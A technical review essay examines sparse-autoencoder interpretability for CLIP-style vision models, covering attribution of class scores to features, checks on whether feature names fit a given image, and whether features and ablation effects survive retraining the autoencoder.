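The test enlarges a picture by one patch in each direction and cuts out two crops, one from the top left and one from the bottom right. For CLIP ViT-L/14, each crop has 16 by 16 patches, and 15 by 15 of them are identical in both, pixel for pixel. Only their positions and a strip of surroundings along the edges differ. The SAE then produces two activation maps for the shared area, $M_1$ and $M_2$, each rescaled to add up to 1. The comparison uses the earth mover's distance (EMD), the smallest average distance one would have to move the activation in one map to turn it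 into the other. The feature's Contextual Dependency Score is:

$$\mathrm{CDS} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5} \frac{\mathrm{EMD}\big(M_1^{(m)}, M_2^{(m)}\big)}{15\sqrt{2}}$$

The sum covers the five pictures that activate the feature most, and dividing by the diagonal of the shared area makes models with different grids comparable. A feature that moves by one patch in every picture scores about 0.05, while one that moves by five patches scores 0.24.

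Most features had low scores, but the histograms had further peaks at higher scores. *Beyond Semantics* places a threshold between them, at 0.20 for this model, which corresponds to an average movement of about 4.2 patches. Features below the threshold count as local and those above it as global. Of the SAE's 32,768 features, 4,881 (15 percent) are global. The share is 29 percent for ViT-B/16 and 32 percent for a ViT-L/14 that takes larger, 336 by 336 pixel images, each with its own threshold.

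The global features are concentrated in outlier tokens, a small number of patch tokens with unusually long vectors. Earlier research found that these tokens often sit in plain background areas and hold information about the whole image instead of their own patch. In ViT-L/14, the average activation of the global features is 172 in outlier tokens and 2.7 in the rest. When the crop shifts by one patch, the outlier tokens often move, and the class token's attention to them shifts by 4.4 patches on average, compared with 1.3 for ordinary tokens. The "Despair" feature may have appeared on a bare floor because the token there was an outlier, though nobody seems to have checked.

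However, a low score does not prove that a feature depends only on its own patch. The two crops share almost 90 percent of their patches, so anything far away that a feature depends on will usually appear in both. For example, the "roaring face" feature could depend on the eyes but always be active on the mouth, and it would count as local by this test.

*Beyond Semantics* then removed each group of features and trained new linear classifiers on the average of the remaining patch information. Their accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, was:

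| Model | Original tokens | Without global features | Without local features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 74.8 | 75.5 | 64.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 80.8 | 81.3 | 78.3 |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 80.7 | 82.1 | 82.9 |

Removing global features slightly improved accuracy in all three models, while removing local features lowered it in the first two and raised it in the third. Local features mattered much more for labelling every pixel with an object class. ViT-L/14's score for overlap with the correct regions fell from 26.7 to 13.9 out of 100 without local features, and to 26.4 without global ones.

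The pixel-labelling result fits the distinction between local and global features well. The classification results are harder to interpret. Removing features improved accuracy in four of the six cases, so the test seems to measure how easily a linear classifier can use the remaining features rather than how much information the removed ones carried. The groups also differ greatly in size. In ViT-L/14, removing the local group removes 85 percent of the features.

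More importantly for attribution, the experiment trains new classifiers after every removal. These classifiers use last-layer patch tokens, which standard CLIP discards when it computes a similarity score. The experiment therefore doesn't directly show whether local or global features raised the "zebra" score of any photograph.

### Using features to locate the evidence for a class

A feature's activation and the class score can depend on different parts of the image, so grass that is prominent in a grass feature's map may be faint in a map of the "zebra" score. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026) uses SAE features to improve maps of the class score.

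The starting point is TransMM, an existing method that combines a transformer's attention weights with gradients to estimate how much each patch affected the predicted class. Šula adds a correction for each patch. If $a_{ti}$ is the activation of feature $i$ in patch token $t$, $v_i$ is its decoder direction and $g_t$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to that token, the patch gets the score:

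$$s_t = \sum_i a_{ti}\,(v_i \cdot g_t)$$

Each term in a patch's total is the feature's activation times its gradient in that patch. Patches with unusually high totals get more weight in TransMM's calculation, and patches with unusually low totals get less, by up to a factor of 10 in the ImageNet experiment.

That experiment used CLIP ViT-B/32 with publicly available SAEs for layers 5, 6 and 10, and 10,000 pictures. Šula measured faithfulness in three ways, each of which replaces patches with an average value and observes the change in the output:

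- SaCo replaces groups of patches separately and checks whether those with higher scores have larger effects. It runs from −1 to 1.
- Faithfulness Correlation replaces random sets of 20 patches and correlates their total score with the change.
- Pixel Flipping is a deletion test with patches instead of features, so a lower area under the curve is better.

| Method on ImageNet | SaCo | Faithfulness Correlation | Pixel Flipping |
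|---|---|---|---|
| TransMM | 0.250 | 0.314 | 8.83 |
| TransMM with SAE features | 0.337 | 0.358 | 8.52 |
| Same, with shuffled decoder directions | 0.242 | 0.250 | 9.70 |

The improvement is substantial on SaCo but small on Pixel Flipping. All three measures also improved for chest X-rays and endoscopy images, although one of those six improvements was not statistically significant. The SaCo score of 0.337 is still well below 1, so the maps often rank groups of patches in the wrong order.

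Shuffling assigns each activation the decoder direction of a different feature. The method then loses its advantage on ImageNet, from which Šula concludes that the meaning of the features is essential. But the formula can be rearranged:

$$s_t = \Big(\sum_i a_{ti}\,v_i\Big) \cdot g_t$$

The term in brackets is the SAE's reconstruction of the token, minus the bias. The correction depends only on this reconstruction, so two SAEs with the same reconstruction and bias would produce the same map even if their features were completely different. Contrary to Šula's description of the control, shuffling the directions ruins the reconstruction, so it would make the method perform worse whether or not the features were meaningful.

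A better control would use the original token instead of the reconstruction, with no SAE. The thesis compares activations alone, projected gradients alone and their product, but none of these comparisons tests whether the SAE is needed. Since the SAEs reconstruct 99 percent of the variance in most layers, the original token might well be equally effective.

The individual terms of the sum do depend on the features, and an explanation in words would need them. For example, Šula found a feature for watermarks and other text that lowered the weight of patches with copyright labels, and a fur feature that raised the weight of border collies' fur but lowered it for Pekinese. These cases come from the 100 pictures where the method helped most, so they are weak evidence of how often the features' effects make sense. In another picture, the fur feature lowered the weight of a giant panda's fur, which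 made the map worse.

The method lowers the weight of watermarks in the map but doesn't change the model, so it can't keep the model from using them as a shortcut, though Šula suggests it probably does. If CLIP did rely on a watermark, lowering its weight in the map would hide that from the user.

### How earlier layers build a feature

An attribution map shows which parts of the image drive a feature, but not how the layers in between compute it. Two stripe features could have identical maps even if one is built from earlier features for edges and contrast and the other from an earlier feature that detects the whole animal.

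Kim and colleagues build a graph that links concepts in one layer to concepts in a later one. They write the earlier layer's activations as weighted sums of concept vectors, pass these sums through the network up to the later layer, and measure how well the result aligns with a concept vector there. They then use integrated gradients to divide this alignment among the earlier concepts. On 100 ImageNet pictures, adding or removing earlier concepts in an order based on these shares changed the later concept faster than using the orders from the other attribution methods they tried.

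They built these graphs for ResNet50, an image classifier without attention, using the centres of activation clusters as concepts. They had also tried SAEs on ResNet50, but in six of the eight layers they list, the error vector was longer than the original vector, so an all-zero reconstruction would have been more accurate. The graph method therefore remains untested on CLIP's SAE features.

One example is a picture of a tiger cat that the network classified as a boxer dog. The graph shows one route from the lower half of the picture through concepts for striped cat faces and legs, and a competing route from the upper half through concepts for boxers. These routes are a useful hypothesis about the mistake. Removing the boxer concepts and checking whether the network then recognised the cat would have tested it.

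Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, study the layers of CLIP itself. Instead of rebuilding a token as an SAE does, a transcoder imitates a step of the computation, here the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token on its own. It receives the MLP's input and predicts its output from a small number of active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, the features of earlier layers also help predict the outputs of later ones:

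$$\hat{y}_j = \sum_{i \le j} c_{i \to j}$$

Here $\hat{y}_j$ is the predicted output of layer $j$'s MLP for one token, and $c_{i \to j}$ is the part that comes from layer $i$'s features. Each earlier layer's score is the share of $\hat{y}_j$ that its part accounts for:

$$C_{i \to j} = \frac{c_{i \to j} \cdot \hat{y}_j}{\|\hat{y}_j\|^2}$$

The shares add up to 1, and a negative share means that a layer's part points against the total.

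Chatzoudis and colleagues first checked whether the transcoder could replace the real MLPs. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, CLIP ViT-B/32 had an accuracy of 80.4 percent. Replacing the MLP outputs in all 12 layers for only the class token gave 80.9 percent. Replacing them for every token gave 80.6 percent when limited to the last two layers, but 68.9 percent across all 12, because small errors in the patch tokens accumulate across layers. The transcoder is therefore least reliable for the early processing of patches, where a stripe detector would probably begin.

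They then tested the shares in the last layer, ranking the source layers separately for each picture. The figures are accuracy in percent after changing the last MLP's output for all tokens:

| Dataset | All source layers | Without the top layer | Only the top four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.3 | 59.7 | 60.0 |
| COCO | 43.3 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 80.5 | 74.9 | 80.6 |

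Chatzoudis and colleagues take this as proof that the shares are faithful. The ImageNet result supports this well, but on COCO, removing the supposedly most important layer lowered performance by only 0.3 points. The comparison also needs a control that removes a random layer or keeps four random ones, because the last MLP's output may matter so little on some datasets that any choice of layers would give a similar result.

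The shares show that each layer's output in the patch tokens comes mostly from that layer's own features, while in the class token it draws on features from many earlier layers. So even a feature that appears only in the class token at the last layer may depend on features from much earlier in the model.

However, the transcoder leaves out attention, so it cannot explain how information about the stripes got from the zebra's flank into the class token. It also scores whole layers instead of individual features, and these scores divide up only what the last MLP adds to a token, not the rest of the token's final content.

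### From a patch to the score

An SAE on the last class token can support the claim that a stripe feature raised the "zebra" score without tracing what activated the feature. The explanation would look the same if the cause were a striped blanket behind the animal or the word "zebra" in a caption. Dreyer and colleagues start with a feature's activation and calculate its effect on the score, while Han and colleagues look for the causes of the activation and don't calculate its effect on the score.

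Covering the flank and measuring the new "zebra" score would show the flank's total effect, which may pass through hundreds of features. To isolate the path through the stripe feature, a researcher could cover the flank, record the feature's new activation, and then put only that value into the class token of the original picture.

In the toy case with three features, removing feature 1 lowers the score by 0.299, but halving its activation lowers the score by only 0.018. So if covering a patch halves the activation, the patch has almost no effect on the score through this feature, even though the patch is important for the feature and the feature is important for the score.

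## Whether a feature's name fits the image

An SAE's features have only numbers at first, so an attribution result is initially something like "feature 14,203 raised the score by 0.03". Someone then names the feature, for example "stripes", usually after looking at the images that activate it most. If a photograph activates the feature much less than those images do, the name may be wrong for that photograph, even if the attribution score is accurate.

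### How a feature gets its name

Dreyer and colleagues name features automatically:

1. They collect the images that activate a feature most (20 in most of their analyses).
2. They turn these images into vectors with MobileCLIP-S2, a separate CLIP-style model, and average the vectors.
3. They compare the average with the text vector of every label in a fixed list, and use the closest label as the name.

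If $\bar z_j$ is the average vector for feature $j$, a label with text vector $t$ gets the score:

$$s_j(t) = \frac{\bar z_j \cdot t}{\|\bar z_j\|\,\|t\|} - \frac{\bar z_j \cdot t_0}{\|\bar z_j\|\,\|t_0\|}$$

Here $t_0$ is the vector of an empty text. Its term is the same for every label, so it doesn't affect which label scores highest. It helps to judge that label, because a negative score means that an empty text matches the images better than the label does.

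Averaging can hide a mixture of subjects. If ten of the images show tigers and ten show pedestrian crossings, the average lies between the two groups, and the closest label may fit only half the images or none.

A feature's name also depends on the list of labels available. For ordinary photographs, Dreyer and colleagues use the class names of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. Most of these are names of things, so a feature for stripes might be labeled "zebra". Some features had no good match in the list, including ones for clip art, game renderings and US states. Rao and colleagues' list of common English words might give the same features quite different names. Dreyer and colleagues also acknowledge that MobileCLIP-S2 can make mistakes with images or words, just as CLIP can.

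### When the feature is only weakly active

Dreyer and colleagues analysed only features active in at least 20 images, which left 17,455 of the 30,000 features in the SAE for ViT-L/14. ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million images with up to 64 active features each, so each of the remaining features is active in roughly 4,700 images on average. The 20 images used to name a feature are therefore about 0.4 percent of the images the name will be applied to.

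Suppose a feature with the name "stripes" is active in 4,700 images, with these made-up numbers:

| Activation | Images | Images that show stripes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 20 | 20 (100%) |
| 4 to 8 | 480 | 360 (75%) |
| Below 4 | 4,200 | 1,050 (25%) |

If the feature has an activation of 3 in a new photograph, the bottom row applies and the photograph probably contains no stripes, even though the name seems perfect to anyone who looks at the top 20.

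A zebra photograph with an activation of 3 is harder to judge. The stripes are in plain view, but at that level the feature may be responding to something else in the picture, such as tall grass or the shadow of a fence. The name can therefore describe the photograph without describing what activated the feature.

The automatic method would probably have named Stevens and colleagues' DINOv2 feature "lamp", which is wrong for the Brazilian pictures that also activated it.

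A feature can be the most active one in an image and still be far below its own maximum. For example, its activation might be 4 when its maximum is 10. Activation times gradient gives small scores only to features that are weak relative to others in the same image, so this feature would still be at the top of the list of attributions, under a name taken from images that look nothing like this one.

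### Clarity and monosemanticity

A feature can only have a good name if the images that activate it most strongly have something in common. Dreyer and colleagues measure this with a clarity score, which is high when a feature's 20 strongest images have similar MobileCLIP-S2 embeddings. Most of the 17,455 features had unexpectedly low clarity scores, so a feature picked at random from this SAE probably has no obvious name, even if the method gives it one.

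Features that can become very active tend to be clearer, with a correlation of 0.75 between clarity and a feature's activation on its 20 strongest images. Dreyer and colleagues conclude that the features most relevant to CLIP's output also tend to be the most interpretable, since activation is part of the attribution score. This is reasonable as a tendency across features, but it is little evidence of how one feature behaves at different strengths, because clarity and activation were both measured on the same 20 images. A feature with high activation on a clear set of top images could still respond to many different things at lower levels.

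Clarity also doesn't depend on a feature's name. Twenty similar pictures of lamps would give the DINOv2 feature a high clarity, whatever else activates it. Kim and colleagues' feature for "three" would probably have a low clarity, because the pictures that activate it don't look alike, but "three" seems to be a good name.

The monosemanticity score, like clarity, measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another, but it gives more weight to pairs of images with high activations. A high score is meant to show that the feature has a single meaning. Both metrics are easy to compute for thousands of features because they need no labels, but they don't show whether people would recognise a feature's meaning.

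### Comparing features with human labels

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared features with labels people had given the images. The images came from CUB, which has bird photographs labeled with 312 attributes such as "breast pattern: striped", and COCO, which has everyday scenes labeled with 80 kinds of object. The SAEs had 128 to 4,096 features and took the class token of CLIP ViT-L/14 or DINOv2 as input.

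For each attribute, they looked for the feature whose activity best matched the labels, as measured by the F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of images with the feature active that have the attribute, with recall, the share of images with the attribute in which the feature is active:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose 100 birds out of 1,000 have a striped breast and a feature is active for 80 birds, 40 of them striped. Precision is 0.5, recall is 0.4 and F1 is 0.44. Someone who says "this bird has a striped breast" whenever the feature is active will be wrong half the time. For claims about one image, precision is more useful than recall.

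Klotz and colleagues count a feature as active whenever its activation is above zero. Weak activations therefore count as much as strong ones, which makes this a much harder test of a name than looking at 20 top-activating images.

They also tried groups of up to three features, counting a group as active if any member is. The software first picks the feature that matches the attribute best, then adds up to two more, each chosen to best cover the images with that attribute that the group still misses. Groups matched the labels better than single features for all four types of SAE, so one name may belong to several features that each cover part of a concept. All the SAEs still did worse than linear classifiers trained on the labels, so CLIP's vectors contain information about these attributes that the features don't separate out.

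The top images for some attributes show what goes wrong:

- For "orange upperparts", all four of the top images showed orange birds, but in three of them the orange was on the underside.
- For "sports ball", all four images were about tennis, and one contained no visible ball.
- For "purple underparts", a rare attribute, none of the four images had it.
- For "striped breast", the images mostly did show stripes, but some of the human labels were wrong.

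A match with labels could still be a coincidence of what tends to appear together, so Klotz and colleagues also changed the images. With Flux2, an image generator that can edit photographs, they made 2,933 pairs of bird pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a solid or striped belly. They made another 2,534 pairs from COCO by removing one kind of object from a scene. For the birds, their score is:

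$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

In each pair, the group of features matched to the added attribute gets +1 if it switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average over all pairs, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same average for the removed attribute. Perfect features would score 2. The COCO pairs only involve removals, so their maximum is 1.

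Klotz and colleagues tested the metrics on trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. The score for image changes fell almost to zero for the untrained SAE and the random activations, and the match with labels also dropped clearly. The monosemanticity score differed little among the three. Since an untrained SAE has learned nothing about the images, a good monosemanticity score is weak evidence that a feature has a meaning.

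The two successful metrics did not always agree. For top-k SAEs on the bird pictures, the match with labels generally improved as the number of features grew to 2,048, but the response to image changes peaked early and then fell sharply. Across all the SAEs, the two scores correlated positively for birds, but not at all or negatively for COCO. So a feature can match the label "striped" across a dataset but not respond when stripes appear on a particular bird.

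Klotz and colleagues recommend SAEs of moderate size. The SAE that Dreyer and colleagues use is more than seven times as large as the largest in these tests. But its training set was much larger than CUB or COCO, so it's hard to say whether the recommendation applies to it.

They also found that the groups for unchanged attributes switched on or off in 21 percent of cases for the birds and 12 percent for COCO. One in five is a high rate for explaining a single picture, though they call both figures low. If changing a bird's belly often switches the features for its wings or beak on or off, those features respond to more than the attributes they are named for. Some of the changes may come from imperfect editing, since a second review rejected about one in ten of the bird pairs that had passed the automatic check.

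### Predicting where a feature is active

If a name is good, someone who knows only the name should be able to predict where the feature is active. Researchers have used this idea for language models, with one model writing a description of a feature and a model then predicting its activations from the description. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted it to images:

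1. They divide each image into a grid of 16 squares, and LLaVA 1.5, a model that accepts images and text, describes the texture, shapes and colours in each square.
2. For a given feature, a language model from Google's Gemma family receives the descriptions and activations for five of the ten strongest images and infers what the feature responds to.
3. The model then receives the descriptions for the other five strong images and five random ones, and predicts the feature's activation in every square.
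4. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Chiaburu and colleagues did this for 27 combinations of three types of SAE, three image models and three datasets. The average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. For SigLIP, the only CLIP-style model among the three, they ranged from 0.06 to 0.35. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions of the squares in one setting, the score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the method depends on what the squares show.

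A feature with a clear meaning can still score low, because LLaVA may leave out the relevant detail or Gemma may guess poorly. Chiaburu and colleagues note that many of the inferred concepts were rather generic.

A high score is also limited evidence that a description is right. The test images are either among the ten that activate the feature most strongly or chosen at random, and a random image will usually activate a sparse feature weakly or not at all. A description can score high by separating these two groups, even if it is wrong for the thousands of images with activations in between.

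To test whether the score matches human judgment, Chiaburu and colleagues gave a similar task to 16 people. On the 14 test images in which the feature was active, Gemma's scores and the participants' scores had a correlation of 0.62, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. That interval ranges from a negligible correlation to a very strong one. The study also covered only two features, branches and water, which are both easy to name. Gemma did better than the average participant on both, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the score matches human judgment on features that are hard to name.

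Chiaburu and colleagues then compared their score with six standard metrics, including reconstruction quality, the share of active features and the monosemanticity score. Only three pairs of metrics had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those correlations had the opposite sign from what SAE theory predicts. Neither the monosemanticity score nor the new score correlated strongly with any other metric. The SAEs' reconstructions accounted for at least 89 percent of the variance in the models' activations, regardless of the SAEs' interpretability scores.

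They conclude that no single metric that works without human labels can establish that features are interpretable. I would draw a narrower conclusion. The correlations compare averages for 27 SAEs, so they show that the metrics rank SAEs differently. Within one SAE, the metrics might still rate the same features as clear. The SAEs were also an odd mixture, with about half of all features active in one type and a fifth in another, compared with 0.2 percent in the SAE that Dreyer and colleagues trained. Even so, a good average on one of these metrics is no reason to trust the name "stripes".

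### Changing a feature and redrawing the picture

Two properties that usually appear together, such as a bird's white tail and its spread wings, are hard to separate by looking at the strongest images or at heat maps of active patches. *From Activation to Intervention* describes a method, RecSAEI, that changes a feature and turns the result back into a picture. If $h_p$ is the token for patch $p$, $a_{pk}$ the activation of feature $k$ in it and $v_k$ the feature's decoder direction, the new token is:

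$$h'_p = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\,a_{pk}\,v_k$$

RecSAEI multiplies a feature by $\gamma$ in the patches that hold most of its activation, so 0 removes the feature and 2 doubles it. As in exact ablation, the rest of each token stays the same. RecSAEI then runs the last layer of the image encoder and passes the patch tokens to a decoder trained to rebuild images from them. In one example, the images that activated a feature most strongly suggested that it represented pale tail feathers, but they also fit the tail's position or birds in flight. Increasing the feature made the tail whiter, which supports the first reading.

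To test whether the redrawn pictures help, the researchers chose 1,000 features for each combination of dataset and image model, and five pairs of images for each feature. The two images in a pair were similar overall, but one activated the feature much more. GPT-5.6-Terra, a model from OpenAI, received an explanation of the feature and had to pick the image with the higher activation. Guessing would give 50 percent. The models were DINOv3, which learns from images alone, and SigLIP 2, a CLIP-style model. Accuracy, in percent, was:

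| Explanation | NABirds, DINOv3 | NABirds, SigLIP 2 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence description | 62.8 | 59.8 | 74.1 | 71.1 |
| Strongest images | 66.3 | 61.0 | 74.7 | 71.8 |
| Strongest images and redrawn pictures | 68.2 | 63.8 | 71.4 | 72.3 |
| Strongest and weakest images | 73.0 | 67.9 | 76.9 | 73.5 |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 69.2 | 76.2 | 73.9 |

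NABirds is a collection of North American birds. SigLIP 2's results were similar on two other specialised collections. On CUB, they were 59.1 percent with the description and 71.1 percent with all the images. On a set of car photographs, they were 61.4 percent with the description and 71.0 percent with all the images.

The biggest improvement came from adding images in which the feature is weak or absent, which take almost no effort to collect. Redrawn pictures added another 1.1 to 1.8 points on the bird and car collections. On ImageNet, they lowered accuracy for DINOv3 by 3.3 points when added to the strongest images alone, and by 0.7 points when the weakest images were also included. For SigLIP 2, they raised accuracy by 0.5 and 0.4 points in the same two comparisons, and 0.4 points is only 20 of the 5,000 pairs. *From Activation to Intervention* suggests that ImageNet's broader categories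 make the right image easier to identify even without redrawn pictures. That would explain why the pictures didn't help much, but not why they lowered accuracy for DINOv3.

One possible reason is that the redrawn picture doesn't always show what it should. The researchers put redrawn pictures back through the image encoder and the SAE, and checked whether the feature had moved in the intended direction. It had in only 64.4 percent of cases for features in patch tokens, compared with 87.0 percent for features in the class token. The decoder can't read the class token, so for those features RecSAEI changes a combination of the patch features that influence them most.

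Putting the evidence into words loses some of it. In a smaller test with 200 features from DINOv3 on NABirds, GPT-5.6-Terra chose correctly 72.9 percent of the time when it saw all the images, but 67.1 percent when it saw only a sentence based on them. An attribution list usually gives people only a word or two for each feature.

### What the name adds to "the model used stripes here"

If GPT-5.6-Terra either identified the right answer from the description or guessed at random, an accuracy of 62.8 percent would mean that the description was sufficient for about 26 percent of the pairs, since guessing would get half of the remaining 74 percent right. That share would be 20 percent for SigLIP 2 on NABirds and 50 percent for DINOv3 with all the images. It would be 42 percent for SigLIP 2 on ImageNet, whose images are more like the zebra photograph.

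These pairs were also easier than many real cases. The stronger image always had an activation above the feature's 85th percentile, and the weaker image had less than 15 percent of the stronger one's activation. Accuracy might well be lower for a photograph with a middling activation. The test also excluded features that are often active in the background, so it didn't cover names like "dry grass".

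The 62.8 percent figure is an average over features, so it isn't the chance that a particular label, such as "stripes", is right. Some names may be nearly perfect and others useless. The mistakes may also come from GPT-5.6-Terra, since a correct name can still be hard to apply to two similar birds. Five pairs are too few to judge one feature, because guessing with a useless name would still get at least four right 19 percent of the time.

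Before saying that CLIP used stripes in a particular photograph, a researcher can check whether the feature's name fits that photograph. A simple first step is to collect other images in which the feature has about the same activation and count how many show stripes. A stronger test is to edit only the zebra's coat, making it plain, and run CLIP and the SAE again. If this edit turns the feature off but an equally large edit to the grass does not, "stripes" is a good name for what the feature detected there. Without such a check, it's safer to write that "a feature that activates most strongly on images of striped animals raised the score by 0.03".

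## Whether the explanation survives retraining the autoencoder

An attribution such as "the stripe feature raised the score by 0.03" is a statement about CLIP only if it would still hold with a different SAE. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights can produce different features. If a stripe feature appears in one run but not in the next, it may result more from the SAE's training than from CLIP.

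### Matching features from two runs

The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so feature 14,203 in one SAE does not correspond to feature 14,203 in another. Researchers have to pair up the features of two SAEs before comparing them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with the Hungarian algorithm, which gives every feature in the first SAE a different partner in the second and chooses the pairs that maximise the average cosine similarity between partners. Picking each feature's nearest neighbour would be simpler, but several features could then share a partner.

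The features were matched twice, once by their decoder directions and once by their encoder weights, which determine what activates them. A feature counts as shared if it gets the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each match.

Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. On Pythia 160M, a small model, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each shared 42 percent of them. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared 30 percent. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

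Some of the unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model that used this description to distinguish text that activated the feature from text that didn't scored 0.865 out of 1, but the feature's partner in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Shared features scored higher on average, but a feature with a good description may still not reappear in a retrained SAE.

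The overlap shrank when the SAEs had more features, or more features active at once, and grew with longer training. SAEs with a penalty on activation overlapped more than top-k SAEs, which Dreyer and colleagues use for CLIP. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, not a list of the features a model really uses. Their results support this for language models, but cosine similarity alone doesn't measure how much the differences between runs matter to a model's output.

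### Removing a feature and removing its partner

For attribution, it matters more whether removing a feature's partner has the same effect as removing the feature itself. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds on the same 4,000 COCO photographs. Li then picked 128 random features from each SAE and used the Hungarian algorithm to find each feature's partner in the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

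For each pair, Li subtracted the first feature's contribution from every token in one layer, ran the rest of the model, and recorded the change in all the output tokens. Li then did the same with the partner, using the second SAE's own activations. If $\delta$ is the change from removing the feature and $\delta'$ the change from removing its partner, the output error is:

$$E = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

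Both sums run over 500 images that Li had not used to train the SAEs. The error is 0 if the two removals have the same effect, and 1 if removing the partner has no effect. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, a bound Li fixed before measuring the three settings. A partner whose effect has the right direction but half the size scores 0.25, so the test allows fairly large differences in size.

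| Setting | Features per SAE | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | Features that pass in all four other SAEs, of 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 512 | 304 (12%) | 50 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 |

SigLIP is the only CLIP-style model here, so its 41 percent is the most relevant figure for CLIP. The share of SigLIP pairs that pass doesn't depend much on the bound, rising from 34 percent at 0.1 to 46 percent at 0.5. About a third of the sampled SigLIP features passed with their partners in all four other SAEs.

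Li also measured the change in SigLIP's pooled image vector, the single vector per image that a search would use. On a new set of 500 images, 43 percent of the pairs passed. This test is close to the similarity score but involves no text, so a pair could fail because the two removals push the image vector in different directions, even if they change the "zebra" score by the same amount.

None of the pairs passed in the two main controls. In the first, Li matched the features to SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, which gave 3,200 pairs per setting. In the second, which Li added after seeing the main results, each feature got another feature's partner, for 4,608 pairs in total. The controls show that a pair doesn't pass merely because both features come from SAEs of the same size on the same layer. They are weak tests, though, because a random direction in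 a space with hundreds of dimensions is rarely close to a learned one, and there is no reason to expect an unrelated feature's partner to have the same effect.

The pass rate depends heavily on the layer and the number of features. With 6,144 features at layer 11 of DINOv2, a setting that Li used to develop the test, 41 percent of pairs passed. Halving the number of features raised the share to 70 percent, and moving to layer 6 lowered it to 12 percent. Dreyer and colleagues' SAE for CLIP has 30,000 features, so by this pattern it would be less stable. But only 64 of them are active at a time, compared with an average of 223 in Li's SigLIP SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose found more overlap when fewer features were active. Dreyer and colleagues' SAE would have to be retrained to show whether the total number of features or the number active matters more.

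People also explain predictions with the features at the top of an attribution list, not with random ones. In four of the five SigLIP SAEs, the features that passed in all the other SAEs accounted for more of the layer's variance than any of 200 random sets of the same size. The top features may therefore be more stable than 41 percent suggests, although Li didn't select features by attribution.

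### Same direction, different patches

Of the 1,338 SigLIP pairs with both cosines above 0.7, 281 failed. Two features can add the same vector to a token and still be active on different tokens. Comparing the pair at the layer where the SAE is attached, instead of at the output, makes this clear. The error there is:

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the two decoder directions. The code cosine, $\rho$, measures whether the features are active on the same tokens in the same proportions, and $r$ is the partner's overall activation divided by the first feature's. The error is small only if all three are close to 1.

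Suppose that in the zebra photograph, one run's stripe feature has an activation of 2 on the flank and neck, and the other run's has an activation of 2 on the flank and legs. The two features have the same decoder direction, so $c$ is 1, and they are equally active overall, so $r$ is 1. But they overlap only on the flank, so $\rho$ is 0.5. Removing the partner takes out too little on the neck and too much on the legs, which makes the error 1, as high as if the removal did nothing.

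Li tested an extreme case by copying each SAE and shuffling the encoder's weights among its features, leaving the decoder directions in place. Every feature then had a partner with a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs in any setting passed. Comparing two SAEs by decoder directions alone could therefore lead someone to conclude that a feature has survived when its effect hasn't.

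The error at the layer also predicts the result of the full test, and computing it in SigLIP takes 0.008 seconds per pair instead of 0.136. A rule that predicted a pass whenever this error was at most 0.25 was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on the decoder and encoder cosines. Li devised the layer-error rule after seeing the results, but it also did better than the cosine rule on new images and on a second sample of features. It can still miss a failure, as it did for a DINOv2 pair with an error of 0.178 at the layer and 0.451 at the output.

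A feature can keep its name after retraining even if its effect changes. Li named a feature after a COCO object category if that category covered at least half of the feature's activation. Only 11 of the 640 SigLIP features got a name. Among pairs in which both features had names, the names matched in all 24 pairs that passed and all 12 that failed. There are too few named pairs to estimate how often a feature keeps its name but not its effect.

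The test also measures error across all 500 images together, so a pair can pass even if the partner fails on some of them. If a feature has an equally large effect in every image, and its partner reproduces that effect perfectly in 400 and does nothing in the other 100, the output error is 0.20 and the pair passes. To check the explanation for one photograph, a researcher can remove each feature separately and compare how much the photograph's similarity score changes. If removing the stripe feature lowers the "zebra" score by 0.03 and removing its partner lowers it by 0.002, the explanation depends on the training run.

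### How well random features do

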